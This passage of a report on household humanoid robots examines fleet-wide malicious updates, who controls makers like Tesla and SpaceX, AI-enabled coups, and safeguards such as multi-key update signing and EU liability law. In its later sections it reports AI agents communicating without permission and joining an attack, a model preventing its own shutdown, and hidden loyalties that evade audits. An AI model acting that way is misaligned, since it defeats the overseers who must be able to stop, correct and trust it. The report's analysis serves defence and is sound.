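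Governments make these purchases under their ordinary budget powers. Sending a robot into a home is a search, so police generally need a warrant or an emergency, as they would to send in an officer. Boston Dynamics' right to disable a Spot used as a weapon applies to police customers too.

No general American law forbids police to kill with a robot. In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to carry explosives to a gunman who had killed five officers, and the blast killed him. Some places now require elected officials to decide in advance whether to allow this. A 2021 California law requires police to get local approval for military equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles. Under that law, San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to allow robots to use deadly force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later.

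In 2018 Congress prohibited people from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the aviation authority's permission, but no equivalent federal law is known for private owners' walking robots. Ordinary gun laws still apply. Massachusetts legislators have proposed a ban on armed robots, with exceptions for the military, but no report had surfaced by early December 2026 that it had passed. Until such laws exist, the makers' pledge not to arm their robots and their terms of sale provide some of the missing restrictions.

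Armed forces have gone further with four-legged robots than with humanoids. In Saudi Arabia in 2024, the US Army tested a rifle mounted on a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign the pledge. Time magazine reported in March 2026 that Foundation, a San Francisco start-up with American military research contracts, had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine for trials.

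A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the department can rewrite it because it is a policy, not a statute.

### Taking robots in an emergency

A government facing a flood, an epidemic or a war might want to use robots that belong to other people. No government is known to have requisitioned a household humanoid, and few laws were written with such robots in mind. But several existing laws are broad enough to cover the robots or the factories that make them.

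| Law | What the government could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| California Emergency Services Act | The governor may commandeer private property in a declared emergency | The state must pay its reasonable value |
| US Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president may make companies put government orders first and allocate their materials, services and facilities | Its old power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and Congress must keep renewing most of the rest |
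| US Military Selective Service Act | The president may take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces | It concerns plants and military supplies, not robots already in homes |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers may make emergency regulations that allow requisition | Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 |
| China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 | The state may requisition civilian resources | The state must first order a mobilisation, and owes compensation |

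California's emergency law is the clearest American example, and both 1X and Figure are based in the state. In March 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom used his emergency powers to prepare to take over hotels and medical buildings for Covid-19 patients. The law's wording would also cover robots, though applying it to a household robot would be new. The US Constitution requires compensation when a government takes private property for public use, so an owner could sue for the robot's value even if the taking was legal.

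A US president who took over Tesla's robot factory without a statute allowing it would face a strong precedent against the move. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not given him that power.

The Defense Production Act lets the US government direct what a maker produces without seizing the company. Trump invoked it in March 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, and a president could likewise order a company to deliver new humanoids to the army first. It is much less certain that the Act could force a maker to send an update that took robots out of their owners' control. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift restrictions on military use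 of its AI model Claude. The Pentagon then imposed a different penalty, so no court decided how far the Act applies to a company's software.

If soldiers collected robots from 500 houses, each robot would still be tied to its owner's account. To give the robots new orders, the army would need either each owner's password or the maker's cooperation. Ordering the maker to send an update would be faster, and the robots could stay in the houses. Somebody trying to seize the state could use the same method.

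## Who would command a whole fleet

Somebody who can release a signed update controls every robot that accepts it, while an intruder who breaks into a single robot usually controls only that one. Releasing an update takes about the same work for a million robots as for ten. Few people at a maker can release one: the engineers who prepare updates, the managers who approve them, and whoever can give those managers orders or replace them.

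### One bad update and a million robots

Suppose a maker has a million household robots in use and sends each update to 10% of them a day. An employee hides a malicious change in one update, such as an instruction to unlock the front door at three in the morning. The maker notices after two days and halts the rollout. By then the change has reached

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 2 = 200,000 robots

The numbers are invented because no maker has a fleet that large. The table shows how the result changes with the speed of the rollout and how long it takes anyone to notice.

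| Share of the fleet updated each day | Noticed after 6 hours | Noticed after 2 days | Noticed after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 robots | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 25,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| 50% | 125,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The table makes slow rollouts look safer than they are, because a slow rollout also gives fewer people a chance to notice. Suppose owners make one useful report for every 200,000 days that altered robots spend in homes. If the maker updates *R* robots a day, the altered robots have spent a total of *R* × *t*² / 2 days in homes after *t* days. The first report should therefore come after about

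*t* = √(400,000 / *R*) days

At 100,000 robots a day, that is two days, as in the example, and by then 200,000 robots have the change. At 10,000 a day, it is 6.3 days and 63,000 robots. A rollout ten times slower therefore alters about two thirds fewer robots, whereas the table suggests nine tenths fewer.

A malicious change could also do nothing until a set date. After ten days, all one million robots would have it, and no owner would have seen anything odd. The maker could catch it only by inspecting the update, which is difficult if the change is in a neural network that nobody can read. A gradual rollout therefore protects owners better against mistakes, which often cause trouble at once, than against an attacker willing to wait.

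Halting the rollout does not fix the robots that already have the change. The maker has to send them a repair, and if the malicious software blocks it, owners would have to switch their robots off by hand. If the robots' planner runs on the maker's servers, there may be no gradual rollout to halt.

Somebody who commanded a whole fleet could do great harm without making any robot violent. They could search the camera pictures from 200,000 homes for one face. They could also stop every robot on the same morning, which would be dangerous if frail people relied on the robots to bring their medicine.

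### Who commands Tesla

A maker's engineers take instructions from its managers. The board normally appoints the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board, so whoever has enough votes can decide who runs the fleet. Tesla is a well-documented example, because Elon Musk has spoken publicly about his influence over its robots and must disclose how many votes he holds.

When a shareholder asked about the difficulties of bringing Optimus to market on 22 October 2025, Musk said he worried that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then lose his position. He said he wanted "a strong influence" over this army, though not control. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla's robot army*, he owned about 13% of Tesla at the time and wanted about 25%.

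Two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay plan that could take him past that level. He would receive roughly $1 trillion in shares if the company's market value reaches $8.5 trillion and it meets targets that include a million humanoid robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. The board estimated that he would then have about 29% of the votes. Building the fleet is therefore one way for Musk to gain more control over the company that runs it. By October 2026 he had not earned any of the plan's 12 instalments, Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role* reports.

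Musk's share of the votes rose anyway, because the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated his 2018 pay award. In *Schedule 13G*, a disclosure to the American securities regulator, Musk (2026) reported 699.6 million shares, or 19.9%. These include 286.4 million from the 2018 award, which he can already vote but won't fully own until he completes a period of service.

The total leaves out the 423.7 million shares of the 2025 plan. Until Musk earns them, Tesla's corporate secretary votes them in the same proportions as the other shares, so they don't change his percentage. Tesla had about 3.95 billion shares in October 2026, according to Tesla Mag (2026). Subtracting the 2025 award leaves 3.53 billion, of which Musk's shares make up 19.8%. Tesla gave the same percentage in the document it sent shareholders before their December vote.

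Musk has only a fifth of the votes, but his opponents would still need years to replace the board. Tesla's nine directors serve three-year terms, and only three seats come up at a time, so shareholders would have to win at two annual meetings to elect a majority of five. In November 2025, 54% of the votes cast supported electing every director annually, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm*. Tesla replied that changing its governing documents requires two-thirds of all outstanding shares. That would be about 2.64 billion votes at the latest count, and the proposal received 1.33 billion.

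On 3 December 2026, Tesla's shareholders re-elected Musk, JB Straubel and the chair, Robyn Denholm, to the board for three years. The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting* reports that CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, voted against all three. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported them but opposed the executive pay. Shareholders now can't replace a majority of the board through ordinary elections before the 2028 meeting. The directors could dismiss Musk as chief executive sooner.

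### SpaceX and the proposed merger

Musk's position is much stronger at SpaceX, his rocket company. Before selling shares to the public in June 2026, the company told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes. The public's Class A shares carry one vote each, while the Class B shares, most of which Musk owns, carry ten. Only the Class B holders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. According to Fortune (2026), pension fund overseers pointed out that he can therefore lose these jobs only by voting against himself.

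Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this clause "not common", because boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive (Miami Herald, *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*). In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a Council of Institutional Investors letter to Musk and his board, pension funds and other investors objected that the extra votes had no expiry date. The council recommends a seven-year limit.

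Shareholders could not easily overcome Musk's votes by suing him either. Under SpaceX's rules, shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must together hold 3% of its shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Tesla shareholders would need a stake of about $45 billion, according to DT Next's *Musk likely to merge SpaceX and Tesla into $4 trillion tech conglomerate*.

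SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and Musk wants to use xAI's model, Grok, as the planner for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. If Tesla does this, the planner will come from a company where nobody can outvote Musk.

Musk would gain a similar position at Tesla if it merged with SpaceX on the terms analysts expect. In October 2026 he disclosed that both boards were considering a merger, which he called a good idea but not a certainty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). Both boards set up committees of independent directors to examine it, and Musk is taking no part in their discussions. But Ira Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, and both companies list him as independent, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026).

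Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, told the December meeting that the companies had made progress but had not reached an agreement. A merger would need Musk's approval at SpaceX and the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to CNA's *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*. DT Next had earlier reported a two-thirds threshold, but Musk has since spoken of a majority.

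If every Tesla shareholder voted and Musk backed the deal, it would need the support of only about 38% of the other shares:

(50 − 19.8) / (100 − 19.8) ≈ 0.38

In practice it would need more, because unvoted shares count against it. The committees could also require a separate vote by shareholders other than Musk.

The bank Barclays estimates that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company but have 56% of the votes, IBTimes UK reports. Other estimates, in Hindustan Times' *Tesla-SpaceX merger*, put his voting share at 57% to 58%.

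| | Tesla | SpaceX | A merged company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's share of the votes | 19.8% | 82.4% in the June filing, about 85% in later reports | 56% to 58%, by analysts' estimates |
| Votes per share | one | one for Class A, ten for Class B | not agreed |
| Who can remove him as chief executive | the board | holders of Class B shares, mainly Musk | not agreed |

### "Strong influence" and the right to dismiss

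Musk's critics take his remark about a robot army as an admission that he wants to command it personally. Electrek, which is openly hostile to him, argues that he began by talking about control and softened the word to "influence" as he spoke. It also argues that people must be able to remove anyone who controls an army. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told IBTimes UK that the pay plan distracted from the real story, which was "complete control".

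Musk says he wants the votes for protection. On the same call he complained that many index funds follow the advice of ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, and that bad advice from them could get him fired. He has also said he wants more votes, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

By Musk's own standard, his holding 25% of Tesla's votes would be acceptable, because the other shareholders could still combine to outvote him. Holding 56% of the votes in a merged Tesla and SpaceX would not be, because the other shareholders together couldn't outvote him. If the merged company kept SpaceX's clause on dismissal, the board couldn't remove him either. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Musk would like to extend his control of SpaceX to Tesla, according to Marketplace's *Elon Musk wants to merge SpaceX and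 Tesla* (2026). He could answer her by agreeing to give up the extra votes in a merger, but he hasn't publicly promised to.

None of this is evidence that Musk plans to use the robots as soldiers. Tesla is building them for factory work and chores, and he may have meant "army" only as a figure of speech. Tesla's rules on dismissal would matter just as much under a successor with worse intentions.

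Boston Dynamics has a simpler chain of command. Hyundai Motor Group bought about 80% of the company from the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2021, including about 20% that the group's chairman, Euisun Chung, bought personally. That majority lets the group replace Boston Dynamics' managers without asking outside investors. Chung therefore has considerable influence, though the listed Hyundai companies that own most of the remaining shares have their own shareholders.

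Even if Musk or Chung held every vote in his company, he would need engineers to write the software change and somebody to sign it before he could misuse its robot fleet. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist.

### Machines in place of people who might refuse

Refusals of this kind have stopped attempts to seize power. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A small group, or even one person, could then take over a country, including an established democracy.

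The argument starts from the claim that rulers depend on the cooperation of others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this point about governments, which cannot antagonise their soldiers and police too much because those forces could overthrow them or let someone else do so. History supports this well, and the same is true of robot makers today. An executive at 1X who wanted to spy on customers through remote sessions, for example, would need operators willing to do it.

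The argument also requires machines that can replace these people. Davidson and colleagues describe AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Figure's robots completed 56% of trials at chores such as folding towels, so a household robot is far from able to replace a soldier.

A household robot could replace an informer much sooner. A secret police force has to recruit informers one by one, and each of them can refuse, lie or protect a friend. The robot already has cameras and microphones in the right rooms, and software can search its recordings continuously. The premise is therefore weak for household robots if the plotters need force, but considerably stronger if they need surveillance.

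The machines must also be loyal to the plotters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Davidson and colleagues, who compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy. Such a system would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a few people. Because developers could derive a whole AI workforce from a few systems, one hidden loyalty could spread to the entire workforce. Davidson and colleagues think leaders within AI projects are most likely to introduce one.

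This premise fits household robots well because a fleet normally runs copies of the same trained network. A robot with a hidden loyalty might obey its owner for years, then follow somebody else's orders on one particular day. The owner could not find this loyalty among millions of parameters, and professional auditors might miss it too. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave test models hidden loyalties. Audits of the models' behaviour often missed them, but checks of the training data worked better.

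A plotter who already controls the maker may not need to build a hidden loyalty into the robots, since an ordinary update can change whom they obey. Secrecy matters when the maker's staff or outside inspectors would object to that change.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the company's next AI system and gradually starts using it for personal ends. With household robots, the exclusive power would be the ability to update them, because only the maker holds the signing key. Access to the robots would not be exclusive, since anyone with enough money could buy one and rival companies make similar models.

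Wiblin's (2025) interview with Tom Davidson distinguishes three ways to seize power with AI. Plotters could take control of the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. A household fleet looks most like the private force, but it would make a poor one because its robots would be scattered across many separate homes.

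The elected leader could make better use of a household fleet. He could use it without any fighting if the maker were willing to hand over pictures of his opponents' homes or switch off the robots of people who organised a protest. The argument that AI could enable a coup is therefore much stronger for military and police robots, which governments can arm and keep together, than for household robots. Davidson and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on household robots, so the weakness of these robots doesn't refute it.

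### If no human gives the order

An AI model that runs a fleet could also act outside its orders, in which case no human would be in command. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents from OpenAI had exchanged messages without permission and taken part in an attack on another company's computers. These agents were software, not robots, so the report doesn't show that a household fleet would behave the same way.

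One reason to take the possibility seriously is that a system pursuing a goal may have an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a description of an extreme case in which an AI resists human efforts to turn it off. Palisade Research observed something similar on a small scale when a model controlling a robot sometimes prevented its own shutdown.

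A fleet that resisted its owners would be a much larger step. The model would have to pursue a goal beyond its assigned chore, hide that goal during the maker's tests, and act on it in many homes at once. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of household humanoids acting together against their orders.

However, robots could act together without planning to. Suppose an update mistakenly teaches their shared model to keep people indoors when a smoke alarm sounds. If a city tests its alarms at noon, thousands of robots will block their owners' doors at the same moment. The cause would be a single error in the model, although it would look like a conspiracy. This seems the most likely way for a fleet to act without human orders in the near future, because it requires no hidden goals and no communication between robots.

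An AI agent working at the maker's offices would have a more direct route to the fleet than a model inside one robot. If engineers let the agent write and test robot software, it could add a change to an update, and the robots would accept it because the maker had signed it. The agent could reach as many robots this way as a malicious employee could. A person who must approve each release could prevent this, but less reliably if that person depends on another AI model to check the code.

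An owner who finds the robot blocking the front door can't tell whether an employee, an intruder, a government or the model itself is responsible, but should stop the robot in any case.

### What limits a fleet's power

For now the fleets are tiny. Makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and hardly any of them do housework. According to MarketBeat, Musk told Tesla's December meeting that Optimus might eventually account for about 80% of the company's revenue, though he called this a rough guess. His timelines have often been too optimistic, so fleets may stay small enough to limit the danger for years. But the danger grows with every robot sold, and at its planned capacity Tesla's Fremont line could build the fleet of a million in one year.

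The robots are also physically weak. 1X says an adult can overpower a NEO. If a bad update reaches 200,000 homes with one robot each, the robots can't help one another, and each may face several people. Heavier and stronger models would be harder to overpower. Even with current models, a toddler or a frail person would have little protection, and a robot needs little strength to unlock a door.

Short battery life limits what a robot can do away from home. Unitree says the G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, and 1X says NEO runs for about four, so neither could guard a street all day. Someone with many robots in one place could run them in shifts. If each robot worked for four hours and then charged for two, a third of them would be charging at any time. Battery life matters much less for spying, because a robot can film and listen while it charges.

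Having several rival makers limits how many robots a single update can reach. If three companies each had a third of a country's robots, a malicious change at one company could affect at most a third of them. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Market growth could strengthen or weaken this protection. A larger market has room for more makers, but mass production gives the biggest makers lower costs. Rivals may also depend on the same supplier. If three brands use one company's language model as their planner, a change to that model could affect all three brands' robots.

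The most important objection is that owners can switch their robots off, provided the off switch works. Unlike soldiers, whom a general keeps together under officers, household robots are near people who have every reason to stop them if they misbehave.

Suppose the owners of the 200,000 altered robots hear a warning from the maker or on the news, and 90% of them switch their machines off within a day. That would leave 20,000 robots running, nearly as many humanoids as the whole industry shipped in the first half of 2026. As fleets grow, each owner can still switch off a robot just as easily, but more owners will be asleep, away on holiday or unable to manage without the robot.

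This protection also depends on the owner and the maker being separate. For now Tesla generally keeps the Optimus robots it makes, including the thousands it plans to put into its Optimus Academy. If Tesla's management gave those robots a bad order, only Tesla employees could switch them off, because there would be no outside owner.

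## Designs and laws that would give owners more control

Owners could keep more of the five powers if makers built robots differently or if the law required them to. Most of the useful designs already exist in some machine, though no household humanoid is known to combine them. Between 2025 and 2028, the European Union is phasing in several laws that affect robots. American owners depend more on state repair laws and on court rulings after accidents.

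### Running the AI on the robot

A robot with local inference runs its AI model on its own computer instead of on the maker's servers. Its owner can still command it when the internet fails or the maker goes out of business, and pictures of the house don't have to leave it. The drawback is a weaker model, because the computer has to share the battery's power with the motors.

Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, compare the power needs of onboard and data-centre computers. The Jetson Thor, the NVIDIA computer inside NEO, draws 40 to 130 watts, while a single data-centre processor draws 1,200 to 1,400. 1X says NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts four hours, which means the whole robot uses about 210 watts on average. A data-centre processor alone would drain that battery in about 40 minutes.

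The most demanding models therefore can't run on the robot's own computer. NVIDIA's DreamZero generates a video of what should happen next and derives the robot's movement from it. To run seven times a second, it needed two data-centre processors, which together have about twenty times the computing power of a Thor. Figure runs all of Helix on the robot, but Physical Intelligence runs its newer model, π0.7, on a separate processor. Chiam and colleagues expect the biggest developers to move the slow planning layer to data centres and keep only the fast layers on the robot. In their test, one processor served seven robots in turn, so makers may have a commercial reason to prefer servers even if owners don't.

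1X has not promised that NEO works offline. Its product page lists a "built-in" language model, but 1X's *Developing NEO's AI Using NVIDIA's Robotics Platform* (2026) describes running models on the robot while "minimizing reliance on external computers", which allows for some reliance. According to The Robot Report, an earlier NEO ran its movement model entirely on board but used a language model running elsewhere for voice control. Unless 1X has since moved that model onto the robot, a NEO cut off from the company's servers might still walk but not respond to spoken commands.

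To offer a real offline mode, a maker would have to fit a fast enough computer, list what works with Wi-Fi and 5G off, let the owner log in without a server, and make sure that no licence expires while the robot is offline. Spot comes closest, since its owners can keep it off the internet and load licence updates by hand. Realbotix sells an optional add-on, Vinci, that handles conversation and vision entirely on the robot. This can keep images in the home, but buyers still need the monthly subscription to operate it.

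### Stops and limits that no update can reach

If a robot's stop circuit is separate from its main computer, software updates can't remove the ability to stop the robot, but the design requires a second processor, which has to be certified. Agility's Digit has a separate safety computer, and Spot has a button on its body that locks out the motors. 1X says the computer that runs NEO's AI also handles safety-critical functions. No description of a separate stop circuit in NEO had been found by early December 2026.

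Makers can also build limits into the motors and gears. 1X gives NEO's top hand speed as 8 metres per second. A moving hand's energy rises with the square of its speed, so if software held the hand to 1 metre per second near people, anyone who removed that rule could make a blow 64 times as energetic. If the gears allowed at most 2 metres per second, the blow could be only four times as energetic. A mechanical limit works equally well against a careless owner, an intruder and the maker. But it also slows the robot when it needs speed, such as when it throws out an arm to keep its balance.

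### Who approves an update

A maker can let owners reverse an update by giving the robot enough storage for two complete versions of its software. The robot installs the new version beside the old one, and the owner can restart from the old one if the robot starts dropping cups after the update. Makers that now prevent owners from going back to an older version for security reasons could instead require someone to hold down a button on the robot's body, which a remote attacker can't do.

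Refusing an update is technically simpler. Owners of Spot or Unitree's robot dogs can already do it, but they then miss the update's fixes too.

A maker could also give up the power to change the software alone. With a threshold signature, the robot installs an update only if at least *k* of *n* key holders have signed it. Suppose the maker, a testing laboratory and an owners' association each hold one key, and any two can release an update. If each key has an independent chance *q* of falling into the wrong hands in a year, the chance that somebody can release a malicious update is

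3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

When *q* is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, against 1% for a single key.

The real improvement would be smaller, because the keys are never fully independent. A government could order all the key holders in its territory to sign, and a laboratory that relied on the maker's own test results would add little protection. The laboratory would also have to test each update on a robot, which would delay good repairs.

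Software developers already use this method. The Update Framework, an open system for distributing software, lets a project require several signatures, and Uptane adapts it for cars. No humanoid maker is known to offer the method. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoids and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

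One of the keys could belong to the owner, who would approve an update by pressing a button on the robot. Suppose a malicious update is offered to 200,000 homes, and a fifth of the owners approve it before anyone notices the problem. The update reaches 40,000 robots instead of 200,000. A good repair would spread just as slowly, so it makes sense to require different keys for different changes. The maker and the laboratory could release an urgent safety repair together, while a new feature or a new use of the camera pictures would also need the owner's approval.

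### Robots that owners can open

Owners can modify an open robot from the start. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have published the drawings and code for the Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a small humanoid whose parts cost under $5,000. The French company Pollen Robotics publishes the software for Reachy 2, a two-armed, wheeled robot sold mainly to laboratories. Unitree's G1 EDU is partly open. It includes a separate computer for developers, but Unitree keeps the walking software closed.

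None of these robots is a finished household helper. Their owners have to assemble, program or repair them, and may have no company to turn to when an arm malfunctions. If the maker shuts down, other people can continue to maintain the software because its code is open. But openness doesn't make the robot's neural networks any easier to understand.

### What European law gives an owner

The EU's rules apply to robots sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based, so they cover a G1 sold in Paris but not a NEO sold in Ohio.

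| Law | When it applies | What it offers a robot's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | since 12 September 2025; design rules for products first sold after 12 September 2026 | access to the data the robot generates |
| Cyber Resilience Act | reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | security updates that the owner can postpone or decline |
| Product Liability Directive | products first sold from 9 December 2026 | compensation without proof of carelessness |
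| Machinery Regulation | products first sold from 20 January 2027 | safety rules, including protection against tampering |
| AI Act | high-risk AI in products from 2 August 2028 | little directly, because machinery now follows its own rules |

The Data Act gives owners more power to see the data their robots generate. Before the sale, the seller must explain what data the product generates and whether it stores them on the device or on a server. After it, the owner or hirer can get the readily available data free of charge and pass them to an independent repairer. The undisclosed reports that the G1 sends every five minutes would be hard to reconcile with these rules. But the Act covers raw readings, not the conclusions the maker draws from them, and it is less clear how far it covers recorded video. The maker can also keep its own copy of the data, subject to privacy law and its contract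 with the owner.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to giving owners a say over updates. Makers will have to turn on automatic security updates by default where these suit the product, and give owners an easy way to opt out or postpone them. Where technically feasible, they will also have to send security updates separately from new features, so an owner could accept a security update without accepting a new subscription. They will usually have to supply security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, though a researcher's demonstration alone doesn't trigger this duty.

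The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian newspaper guide for owners of robot lawnmowers, explains that nobody must be able to alter a machine's software secretly, and that a robot that learns as it works must stay within its working area. Shops may still sell devices that were on the market before the starting date. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* reports a reminder from the Cypriot labour inspectorate that the rules also cover machines for personal use. It gives the starting date as 14 January, which was the date in the regulation before it was corrected.

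According to the inspectorate, anyone who substantially modifies a machine counts as its manufacturer and must certify it again. That would discourage a workshop from selling rebuilt humanoids. The Regulation exempts private individuals who modify a machine for their own use, but a maker may still respond to the tampering rule by locking everyone out, including the owner.

The AI Act will regulate humanoids less than its reputation suggests. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives August 2028 as the new start date for the rules on high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts. A humanoid would normally count as machinery, and according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, the same reform exempted machinery from the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation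 instead.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that technical standards can't replace legal protection in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of the reason. A family would have the same difficulty finding out why a humanoid walked into a guest. The standards for walking robots are also unfinished, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to carry out risk assessments with current technical standards until the new ones appear.

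### Repair and software locks

American repair rights differ by state. Minnesota's law, in force since July 2024, requires manufacturers of most digital electronics to supply owners and independent workshops with the same parts, tools and manuals that authorised repairers get. Its definition of covered products seems broad enough to include a household humanoid. Oregon also forbids makers from using software to block replacement parts in products dating from 2025 or later. California, where 1X and Figure are based, requires makers to support many products for seven years after production ends, but the law covers only listed types of electronics and appliances, and a humanoid may not fit any of them. The EU's repair directive, which member states must write into national law by 31 July 2026, covers listed products such as vacuum cleaners and washing machines, not humanoids.

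A right to spare parts doesn't include a right to change the software. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break a digital lock that protects copyrighted software, even on a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The 2024 exemptions let owners of consumer devices bypass a lock for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, which means restoring the device to its original specifications. An owner could therefore probably bypass a lock to make a replacement hand work on a NEO, but not to remove 1X's block on cooking. The exemptions don't allow anyone to sell a tool for breaking the lock, so they help few owners who can't write their own.

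### Why a liable maker holds on to control

Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect came from software within its control or from a missing safety update. The directive treats a product as within the maker's control for as long as the maker can send it updates.

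A maker that pays for injuries has reason to keep the ability to update its robots remotely. Suppose again that 10,000 robots together fall ten times a day, and that one fall in a hundred injures somebody, at a cost to the maker of €50,000. If the maker can fix every robot remotely within a day, it can expect to pay about €5,000. If it has to call the robots into workshops, and none is safe until the work finishes after 60 days, it can expect to pay €300,000. The numbers are invented, but the difference shows why a company lawyer would rarely recommend giving up remote updates.

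A maker could instead cut its own access, and with it most of its responsibility for later defects. The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act will from December 2027, making it harder for makers selling in Europe to stop supporting their software.

Liability can also push makers towards better designs. Under the EU's product liability directive, a robot that becomes dangerous when its internet connection drops may count as defective, so makers have a reason to run the balance and stopping controls on the robot itself. If an intruder exploits a security flaw that made the robot defective, the maker still owes the victim full compensation and can't limit it by contract. A clause like 1X's $200 cap therefore wouldn't work against an injured European. A breach of privacy alone gives no claim under the directive, so owners couldn't use it to claim for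 leaked bedroom pictures alone.

When people can use the new rules depends on where they live. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing them into national law by late summer. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland still had no draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A private person can't rely directly on a directive against a company, so a guest injured in Dublin may have to use the older Irish rules until parliament acts.

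Britain is further behind. The Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on bringing software and AI under the country's strict liability regime, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### One broken wrist, two legal systems

Suppose a woman in Cologne buys a humanoid in January 2027. In March the maker discovers that the robot sometimes swings its arm backwards as it turns, and sends an update to fix this. The update also moves ironing to a more expensive subscription, so she refuses it. In April the robot turns round at a party and breaks a guest's wrist, which costs him €10,000 in treatment and lost wages.

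The guest can claim from the maker under the new German law. The update alone doesn't prove that the old software was defective, but hitting someone who is standing still is probably an obvious enough malfunction for a court to presume a defect. The maker will point out that the owner refused the update, but that shouldn't reduce what it owes the guest, because the omission was a third party's and not his own. The fault was also in the robot when she bought it, and the maker can't claim it was undiscoverable, since its own engineers discovered it.

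The maker would therefore pay the guest the full €10,000 and could try to recover part of it from the owner under national law. The owner could argue that the maker had tied a safety repair to a price rise. If the arm had hit the owner instead, a court could reduce her compensation if it found that she had been negligent in refusing the repair.

The result could change if the fault were a security hole that appeared only after the sale. The directive's introduction says a maker should not be liable for a missing security update that it supplied but the owner did not install. The guest might then have to claim from the owner or the intruder. Such fault-based claims are one reason to consider separate AI liability rules, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over bringing them back.

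In the United States, the answer depends on the state. The guest could sue the maker over a defective design, and in many states he would have to show that a safer design was feasible. The refused update is good evidence of that, since the maker had released it before the accident. He could also sue the owner for negligence, because she knew about the repair. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the maker and 40% on her, some states would let him collect only $6,000 of a $10,000 loss from the maker. He would have to collect the rest from her, probably through her home insurance. Any liability limit in the maker's contract would bind at most the buyer, since the guest never signed it.

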